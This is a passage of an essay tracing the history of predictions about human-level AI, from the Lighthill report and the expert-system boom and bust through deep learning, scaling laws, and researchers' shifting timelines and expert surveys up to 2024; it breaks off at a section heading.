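Faster computers hardly help. Searching one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by 35, and searching two further multiplies it by 1,225, so a machine a thousand times faster cannot search even two half-moves further in the same time. This is what Lighthill meant when he wrote that the explosion rapidly cancels out any gain in computer power.

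The same thing happens outside games. A program might answer questions by trying every combination of three facts. With 100 facts, there are 161,700 combinations, which a computer can get through quickly. With 10,000 facts, there are about 167 billion, so a hundred times as many facts takes about a million times as much work. Many programs of the period dealt with worlds about as small as the 100-fact example, such as a table top with a few coloured blocks.

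A heuristic that keeps only five of the 35 moves at each turn shrinks a search six half-moves deep from 1.8 billion lines to 15,625. But choosing the right five takes knowledge of chess. Lighthill concluded that programs worked "when and only when" people had given them a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. One of his best examples was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

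McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to deal with it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the field's main purpose, which McCarthy saw as the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not the results explained the brain or automated anything.

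But McCarthy admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He also wrote that the inventors of general schemes, including the General Problem Solver, had published predictions with specific dates that might have come true if the schemes had been right, but "regrettably they were mistaken". He bet £250 that chess programs would get beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, and lost. His defence of the field also makes its early forecasts harder to excuse, because the people who made them knew about the combinatorial explosion.

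### How far confidence fell

In 1972, while Lighthill was writing, Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower figures and labels them as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

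These answers are optimistic for a field that was supposedly losing hope. Well over half of the respondents expected human-level machines within fifty years, though only about a quarter gave a date as early as the founders had. The time allowed by the earlier predictions ran out in 1992 and the fifty-year limit passed in 2022, so the respondents who said "more than 50 years" have the best record.

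The poll cannot show that confidence had fallen, since there was no earlier one to compare it with. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question from before 2005. The evidence for the three decades in between is what people published and what they later remembered.

Historians disagree about when the first AI winter happened. Russell and Norvig date the field's "dose of reality" to 1966–1973, starting with the ALPAC report. Others put the beginning near 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI spending. Congress had by then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which made DARPA favour military projects over basic research. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepts that basic research struggled in the 1970s but says the promise of applications kept total funding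 up.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a British group building robots could lose its grant in the same years that an American group with a practical application was hiring. The historians agree much more about what researchers believed, so the first winter was a clearer fall in expectations than in funding. Muehlhauser's sources all seem to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most of the field had begun to see how hard human-level intelligence would be. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist, remembered finding "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, but by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Nilsson himself says that researchers turned away from general problem-solvers in the 1970s partly because building them was "very hard".

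### Rules taken from specialists

Lighthill had found it disappointing that programs needed so much human knowledge, but researchers now relied on that knowledge deliberately. They built *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from specialists to a narrow task. Senator recalls the slogan of the time, "in the knowledge lies the power".

An expert system had two main parts. The first was a collection of if-then rules, and the second was an *inference engine*, a general program for applying them. Imagine a system for garages with these two rules:

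- If the lights are dim and the engine will not turn, then the battery is flat.
- If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then replace it.

A mechanic types in that the lights are dim, the engine will not turn and the battery is six years old. The first rule applies, so the inference engine adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. The second rule then applies, and the system recommends a new battery. Programmers call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the inference engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as replacing the battery, and looks for rules and facts that would support it. In both cases the garage can add a rule without rewriting the inference engine. Because the system deals only with car faults, it has relatively few possibilities to search.

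The most famous commercial system was R1, or XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its computers. Russell and Norvig estimate that it was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986, but A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* gives $25 million. The company had 40 expert systems in use by 1988. DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. During the 1980s, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

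In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. An American research consortium formed in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement over expert systems was mainly about useful commercial products, though he calls the evidence mixed. The historian Daniel Crevier remembered believing at the time that broad AI might be many years away but that programs which captured an expert's decisions were nearly within reach. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, considered the systems largely twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, none of which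 relied on expert systems.

Some customers did expect more. Schank told a story about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer was excited about putting everything a person knows into a computer. When Schank said nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer answered, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

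### The warning of 1984

Schank told the story during a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later: the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles had failed, Japan had given up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up had collapsed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects so that they could still get money. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

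Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they were staffing the groups with employees who had read a book about AI. He feared that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department and research funding would suffer. He also admitted that one of his own forecasts had failed. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do all the things he had promised in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now thought that even fifty years might not be enough.

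Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer. He thought the officials running government programmes were "pretty level-headed" and that their funding would probably continue. Four years later, according to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. The article dates the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers to 1987.

### Why the boom ended

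Expert systems were *brittle*: they became unreliable when a case was at or beyond the limits of their rules, because they had no common sense. If a car's battery was more than five years old, the garage system above would recommend a new one even if the driver had just left the headlights on overnight. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but other cases turn up, and every new rule has to fit with the existing ones.

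Expert systems were also expensive to maintain because they could not learn, so whenever the world changed, somebody had to change the rules by hand. A History of AI reports that XCON eventually needed 59 technical staff and still could not keep up with Digital's changing products. Collecting the rules was slow too, because specialists found it hard to explain what they knew. Several companies sold "shells", inference engines with no rules in them, but Senator explains that the shells made a poor business because most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge.

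Cheaper computers also contributed. Many expert systems ran on workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. General-purpose machines from companies such as Sun had far more customers and soon outperformed the Lisp machines at a much lower price. IEEE Spectrum attributes the crash in the market for expert systems to this. It explains the decline of the firms that made Lisp machines better than that of expert systems themselves, since Senator notes that the software became available on ordinary PCs, and the systems would have been brittle and hard to maintain on any computer.

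Senator adds a reason that has little to do with technology. Many systems automated only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, for instance, so even an excellent diagnostic program would not save much time.

McDermott's worst case partly came true. Companies closed their AI groups, and the Fifth Generation's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s. But rules remained useful, and software firms such as Oracle built them into database systems, where people no longer thought of them as AI.

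### Working under other names

The collapse damaged the field's reputation as well as its budget. Usama Fayyad was completing his AI doctorate in 1991, and by his later account employers were turning away all AI specialists. According to Senator, researchers avoided the term "AI" in grant proposals and wrote about "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization" instead. By the 1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum, neither hand-written rules nor neural networks were fashionable among academics.

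Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had described the pattern while the boom was ending. In *AI: great expectations*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) wrote that expert systems had just entered their bust and that neural networks were the next fashion. Neural networks had also been fashionable in the early 1960s, and he noticed that the older researchers seemed "immunized". He doubted that intelligence has a single key and thought it was a large collection of simpler processes, which researchers would have to work out one at a time over "the next few years and decades".

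Brooks republished the column 37 years later and took back part of it in a commentary. He had mocked Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, for predicting in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English and would no longer need to program computers. When Brooks reread Widrow's paper, he found only the claim that people would teach the new machines in "the language of men", and he admitted that he had overstated it. He also granted that Widrow had been "directionally right", since people now ask neural networks to write programs.

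Brooks still thinks Widrow's prediction was unwarranted when he made it. Widrow's next planned machine had about 1,500 adjustable weights. Today's language models, Brooks writes, needed more than a billion times as many, and decades of work by thousands of people. A forecaster can thus be right about what will happen without having good grounds for saying when. The 1988 column, by contrast, gives no date for human-level machines, so nobody can score it as a timeline.

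AI research carried on in the meantime, mostly with narrower aims. IBM's Watson, for example, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Brooks complained in 2002 about the "stupid myth that AI has failed" when it was "all around you all the time". Müller and Bostrom wrote that building a general machine had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most of the field, and that only a small minority worked directly towards it, typically under the name of artificial general intelligence.

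### Dating human-level AI from computing power

A few writers kept predicting when machines would reach human-level intelligence or surpass it. Muehlhauser's collection includes three predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the trend in computer speed to project when computers would match it. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on trends in computing power, predicted human-level machines by 2029. Many people with such views knew each other through mailing lists about the technological future, and this group made 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection.

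The calculation is simple. Let C be the computing power that a certain sum buys today, B the power of the brain, and d the number of years in which computing power per dollar doubles. The wait is then

d × log₂(B / C)

Suppose, in round numbers, that in 1990 an affordable computer performs 10⁹ operations a second, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴, and computing power doubles every 18 months. To match the brain, the computer has to become 100,000 times faster. That takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years, which gives a date of 2015.

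Nobody knew the power of the brain accurately, but even a large error in B changes the forecast date fairly little. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, the computer would need about ten more doublings, which would move the date by 15 years, to 2030. This made the forecast look sturdier than one based on the progress of a particular program. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time. If computer power doubled every three years, the original wait of 25 years would become 50.

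The weak premise is that a computer as powerful as a brain will be as intelligent as one, or soon will be. The formula has no term for knowing what program to run. Shannon had raised this objection earlier, arguing that nobody could describe the brain exactly enough for a computer to imitate it. McCarthy took a similar view in 1977, when he said that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and might take anything from five to 500 years.

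The same premise led Edmund Berkeley, an early writer on computers, far astray in 1949. Impressed that the ENIAC could do 500 long multiplications a second, he envisioned machines that would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks estimates that a ten-cent chip now multiplies about 100,000 times faster than the large computers of Berkeley's day, yet it cannot do any of those jobs. The machines that do take dictation and translate are about a million times faster than that chip, and they also depended on more than fifty years of research.

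The extrapolators could reasonably reply that cheap computing makes the right program easier to find. Researchers can try more ideas when each experiment costs less. Some methods also work only on a large scale, and neural networks turned out to be one of them. The cheap computers that had ruined the makers of Lisp machines gave researchers enough power to run networks with many layers, as IEEE Spectrum recounts. But for most tasks there was still too little digital data to train them on.

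## 2012 to 2023: deep learning and the researchers who changed their minds

The shortage of training data ended first for photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, led a team that gathered millions of pictures from the web and paid people online to label them. From 2010, researchers competed each year to write programs that could sort pictures from this collection, called ImageNet, into a thousand categories. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network with many layers. Each program could offer five labels per picture. Their network's five labels did not include the right one for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

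### Why ImageNet surprised specialists

A specialist in 2011 had good reasons to expect little from neural networks, which had been fashionable in the early 1960s and again around 1990 but disappointed both times. The computer scientist Richard Sutton recalled in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the best vision programs looked for features people had designed, such as edges. Expert systems had also worked only when people supplied the knowledge, so specialists could reasonably think vision would need the same.

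The Toronto network had to learn its own features. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning* that it had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable parameters, and that it learned from roughly a million examples. During training, the network labels a picture, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. The algorithm then changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, some neurons respond to simple patterns such as horizontal lines, and others to more complex parts of objects.

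Researchers had been using backpropagation since the 1980s, but computers had since become much faster. A journalist in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* puts the gain over the decades at a billion times. Marcus, one of deep learning's best-known critics, agrees that more data and computing power helped make the method practical for the first time. The sceptics had been right about the networks of 1990, but they committed the first-step fallacy in reverse by assuming that a method which failed on a small scale would also fail on a large one.

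The victory persuaded people that neural networks could recognize images, but not that human-level machines were close. Google bought the Toronto team's company the next year, but Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that Hinton believed for years that neural networks were inferior to human brains.

### Why AlphaGo came early

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Two years earlier, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, had guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional.

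His guess was sensible. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead means checking about 244 trillion lines, over 100,000 times as many as in chess. Programs were also poor at judging an unfinished game. Counting the pieces in chess gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but every stone in Go is worth the same, and strong players often see that a position is good without being able to explain why. Dreyfus had argued in the 1960s that programs lacked this sense of the whole board.

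AlphaGo learned the kind of heuristics that programmers had been trying to write by hand since the 1950s. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position, so the program could ignore nearly all other lines of play. DeepMind trained the networks on games between strong human players and then had the program play against itself.

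A sceptic could still reply that Go has fixed rules and unlimited practice games. Marcus thought deep learning would probably work best in stable settings like this, and he warned against reading too much into success at games. An earlier DeepMind system had learned to play the Atari game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and people said it had discovered how to tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they changed the height of the paddle, a change that would hardly trouble a person who understood what a wall and a paddle were.

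### What Sutton and Marcus disagreed about

By 2018 deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, also held records in speech recognition and translation. Marcus suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten weaknesses and argued that many of them arise because networks do well on cases close to their training examples but badly on cases outside them.

His simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to output the same number they received. The numbers were in binary, with one neuron for each digit, so 12 was 1100. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They then correctly copied some even numbers left out of training, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111), for example, a network output 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input neuron was never on during training, and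 the network never learned to switch on the last output neuron. People who see 2 become 2 and 12 become 12 usually grasp the rule and apply it easily to 15.

The larger networks of 2017 had related problems. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and combine it with other methods. He also feared that chatbots and driverless cars would disappoint investors and bring on another AI winter.

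Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and reward, gave nearly the opposite advice in March 2019. He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own knowledge into a program, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and a more general method that used far more computation eventually overtook it. When massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, because they had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computing. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, much more computation becomes available, and general methods such as search and learning can use it.

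Sutton and Marcus agreed about a good deal. Marcus accepted that learning from huge datasets works very well for perception, and Sutton did not claim that the networks of 2019 could already reason like people. Both used the example of *convolution*, a built-in constraint that helps a network recognise a cat wherever it is in the picture. Sutton cited it as one of the few built-in structures that modern vision systems keep, and Marcus as a case where the right structure had solved a whole class of problems.

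Sutton and Marcus disagree about where a machine will get the ability to form abstract rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Sutton thinks general learning methods will produce this ability if they have enough computation, and that researchers who build it in will hold back progress. Marcus thinks more of the same training will not be enough, and that people will have to add other kinds of mechanisms.

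Neither man's evidence could settle this in 2019. All four of Sutton's examples are tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of data. The online encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a later study of twenty years of computer-vision papers that supports him, but vision was already one of his examples. Marcus raised different kinds of cases, such as how a machine would learn to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes when no training set contains the answer. His own experiments, however, used tiny networks. He reported that adding neurons and layers had not helped, but ImageNet had just shown that small networks can be a poor guide to how large ones perform.

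Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in Montreal that December. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) is partly Marcus's reflection on the debate. Within a few months, researchers at OpenAI had much better evidence about the effects of making a network larger.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models, from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, by giving a probability to each possibility. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its *loss* on that token is −ln p, so better predictions mean a lower loss. When data and training time were not the limit, the average loss of a model with N parameters followed a *power law*:

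L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives these values for three sizes of model:

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84, and each doubling by 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computation. The exponent for computation is only 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

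The power laws held across several orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no sign of them levelling off at the largest scales. Before these results, a sceptic could reasonably have expected the benefits of size to run out soon, as they had for many methods in AI. A laboratory could now estimate roughly what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it, which nobody had been able to do for the General Problem Solver or expert systems.

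The same formula also gives a sceptic something to work with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, with such a small exponent, a large multiple of computation may buy only a modest reduction in loss. The simple law also cannot hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because it would eventually take the loss to zero. People do not write predictably enough for that. Later researchers added a constant to represent the unpredictability of text itself, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024):

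L(N) = floor + (A / N)^α

If the floor were 1.7, for instance, no model of any size could reach the 1.67 in the table. Other researchers fitted different numbers for the formula in 2022, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the fit can depend on the design and size of the models.

It is also unclear why the scaling laws hold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes networks trained on random walks through a random graph, whose loss followed a power law even though the data contained none. The power laws in language, where a few words are very common and most are rare, may therefore not be the cause. Forecasts of AI based on these trends relied on a pattern that had been very dependable but that nobody fully understood.

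### GPT-3 and the limits of predicting loss

A lower loss means better guesses about the next token, but the formula does not predict what else a model will be able to do. OpenAI tested this later in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study. Its loss stayed close to the trend. GPT-3 could also often do a task, such as translation, after people typed in a few examples, with no further training. This was more surprising, because in early 2020 it was reasonable to think that larger models would write smoother prose and learn little else.

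OpenAI's tests of arithmetic offered evidence for both sides of the older dispute. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time. Nobody had built in any rules of addition, so this fits Sutton's view that a general method can acquire new abilities with scale. But GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 80% on three-digit sums and 25% on four-digit ones. A child who has learned to carry digits can add longer numbers the same way, so the model seems not to have fully learned the rule, as Marcus would have expected.

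### A consensus that researchers only imagined

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language with computers, for their own opinions and for a guess at everyone else's (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the researchers who met that criterion.

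One question was about a strong form of Sutton's lesson, the claim that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. The average guess was that 47% would, the largest error in the survey. In the same survey, 72% thought the field was focusing too much on scale, while the average guess was 58%.

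Part of this error may come from the way people guess. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and somebody with no idea will often choose the middle one, which pulls the average towards 50%. But this cannot explain the answers about linguistic theory. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, yet the average guess was well below half. Researchers overestimated support for scale and underestimated support for its rivals, but they knew that some questions were divisive. When asked whether a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, 51% agreed, and the average guess was 49%.

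Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what most of the community thought. A researcher who judged opinion from famous papers and social media would have heard a lot from enthusiasts for scale. The survey sample is biased, since 58% of respondents were in the United States, 73% were academics, and many had found the survey through Twitter. Even so, the respondents were guessing the views of this same group of active researchers, and they were wrong by 30 percentage points.

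Respondents could reject the statement about scale without being very pessimistic about AI, because the statement was very strong. In the same survey, 57% said that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. The survey shows what specialists believed a few months before ChatGPT, but a majority of them could have been wrong about what scaling would do.

### ChatGPT and Hinton's new dates

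OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had made it by training a relative of GPT-3 further on conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Until then, people had little reason to expect much from a chatbot. Facebook had launched a general-purpose assistant called M in 2015 but later cut it back to narrow jobs such as calendar entries, and GPT-3 often produced fluent nonsense. ChatGPT contained little new science, but it let researchers and millions of other people question a model at length. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better.

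Hinton left Google that spring and told an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* includes his estimates from that time. In March he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. In May he gave his old estimate to the *New York Times* as "30 to 50 years or even longer". Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

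His two later accounts of his earlier opinion differ a little, but in 2015 he had told a writer for the *New Yorker* that he expected AI of this kind no sooner than 2070. His new range was 2028 to 2043, so even its latest date was 27 years before 2070.

One of several reasons Hinton gave for changing his mind was that large language models seemed to store knowledge more efficiently than the brain. He said that they have about a trillion connections and the brain about a hundred trillion, yet GPT-4 probably held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. On those figures, the model stores 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. He concluded that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

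He also pointed out that digital systems can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a model each study different data, they can average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. People have to teach each other slowly, in words. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports Hinton's analogy of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices trends that a doctor with a thousand would miss.

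Finally, GPT-4 had solved a puzzle he did not expect it to. He told it that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Five years earlier, Marcus had written that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with anything like human accuracy.

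Some of these reasons support an earlier date better than others. Digital copies could share their weights long before 2023, so that argument explains why machines might overtake people but not why it should happen sooner than he had thought. The comparison of connections suggests that GPT-4 may store knowledge very efficiently. But it trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may still need many more examples than a person to learn something, which was one of Marcus's complaints. Although it is only one example, the puzzle is better evidence about the date because he had not expected that result so soon.

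Hinton's range has hardly moved since. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that he gave 4 to 19 years in April 2025 and calls this a significant acceleration. In calendar years, though, that is 2029 to 2044, a year later at both ends than his 2023 estimate. But he also said there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years.

### Bengio and Hofstadter

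Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. He wrote on his blog that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but that progress had accelerated unexpectedly. He thought the new systems could pass Turing's test.

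In July, Bengio told the US Senate that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Both estimates include "decades", so it is hard to tell how far his view had moved, but he no longer ruled out the next few years.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote the prize-winning book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had to change his expectations more. In Kim's 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind to approach the human level. Now, he said, "some part of me says five years, some part of me says 20 years", and another part had no idea. He had learned about computers around 1960, when the slightest typing error ruined a program, and he had thought of AI as the remote goal of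 making rigid machines behave fluidly. Then computers won at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry.

Hofstadter was especially surprised that deep thinking could come out of a model like GPT-4, in which signals pass through the layers in only one direction. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, a post with excerpts from the interview, replied that such models do have a kind of loop, because they add each token they produce to their input and then process the whole text again.

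The change was also less sudden than it looked. According to the same post, Hofstadter had been voicing such worries in private since at least 2014, even though he later criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 energetically in public. He changed his mind about how fast AI was improving, but he did not come to trust the new systems. He told Kim about a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that treating such systems as reliable authorities is "a deep mistake".

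### LeCun, who did not move

LeCun knew the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio did, and he had developed the convolutional networks that made the ImageNet victory possible. He agreed that machines would one day surpass people. But in early 2023 he called large language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI, meaning they led away from it. He thought that people and animals learn most of what they know from the physical world, and that a model trained on text misses that knowledge.

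The three prize-winners had seen the same systems but drew different conclusions from their fluency. Hinton saw GPT-4's answer about the paint as the kind of common-sense reasoning that AI researchers had failed for decades to produce. LeCun thought fluent language easily fools people into overestimating a machine's intelligence, so better conversation gave him little reason to change his forecast. He was waiting for machines that could learn how the world works by watching it, as a baby does.

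## 2006 to 2026: what surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers expected than the 2023 opinions of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, three famous people in a field of many thousands. Surveys resumed in the 2000s after a gap of more than thirty years.

### The first polls

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said "never", so the median answer was later than 2056.

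In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of passing Turing's test by 2040. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 answers at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford, and the median estimate for the arrival of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. These dates are much earlier than those of 2006, but the difference may only reflect who goes to such conferences.

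Bostrom and Vincent Müller also tried to reach other researchers for their survey of 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among all 170 respondents and 2050 among those from a list of the 100 most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom had written to everyone on that list that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered. They asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but only 29 of the 100 replied. They also said in the letter that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have discouraged people who thought the dangers imaginary.

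### Four rounds of the same questions

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of the two earlier rounds, so changes between rounds are more informative than changes between the small polls. The surveys also define HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring machines to beat people at every task. The two definitions are easy to confuse. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues quote Müller and Bostrom's definition when they describe AI Impacts' results.

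The figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues and their earlier paper on the 2016 round. Those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| When researchers answered | Replies | Response rate | 50% year for every task (HLMI) | 50% year for every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
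| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some reports give 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast year for HLMI, the figure AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that small changes to their code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the first survey round to 18 in the last. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two rounds. The other 19 are a real change in the forecast, and nearly all of it came after the summer of 2022. In the six years before that, the pooled date moved by only one year, even though AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol's successors and GPT-3 learned to translate from a few examples.

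The largest change, 13 years, took place in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had widened its sample in the meantime from two publication venues to six, which might have brought in people with different views. But Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest, so it seems that researchers did change their minds.

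Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, and respondents estimated when a leading laboratory could get a machine to do each one within a year of deciding to try. Between the two surveys, the dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the forecast date for machines doing every task was 14 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016.

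ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that one general method could learn most tasks, rather than each task needing a separate invention. They might then expect the last task to follow soon after the others instead of far in the future, even if they thought the next few were no nearer than before. But nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, and the task dates could not have moved earlier by as many years, since most were already less than ten years away.

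The typical researcher came to expect HLMI sooner, but views about what would follow it barely changed. In 2022 and 2023, respondents considered the argument that machines doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI also stayed at 10%.

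### What a pooled 50% can hide

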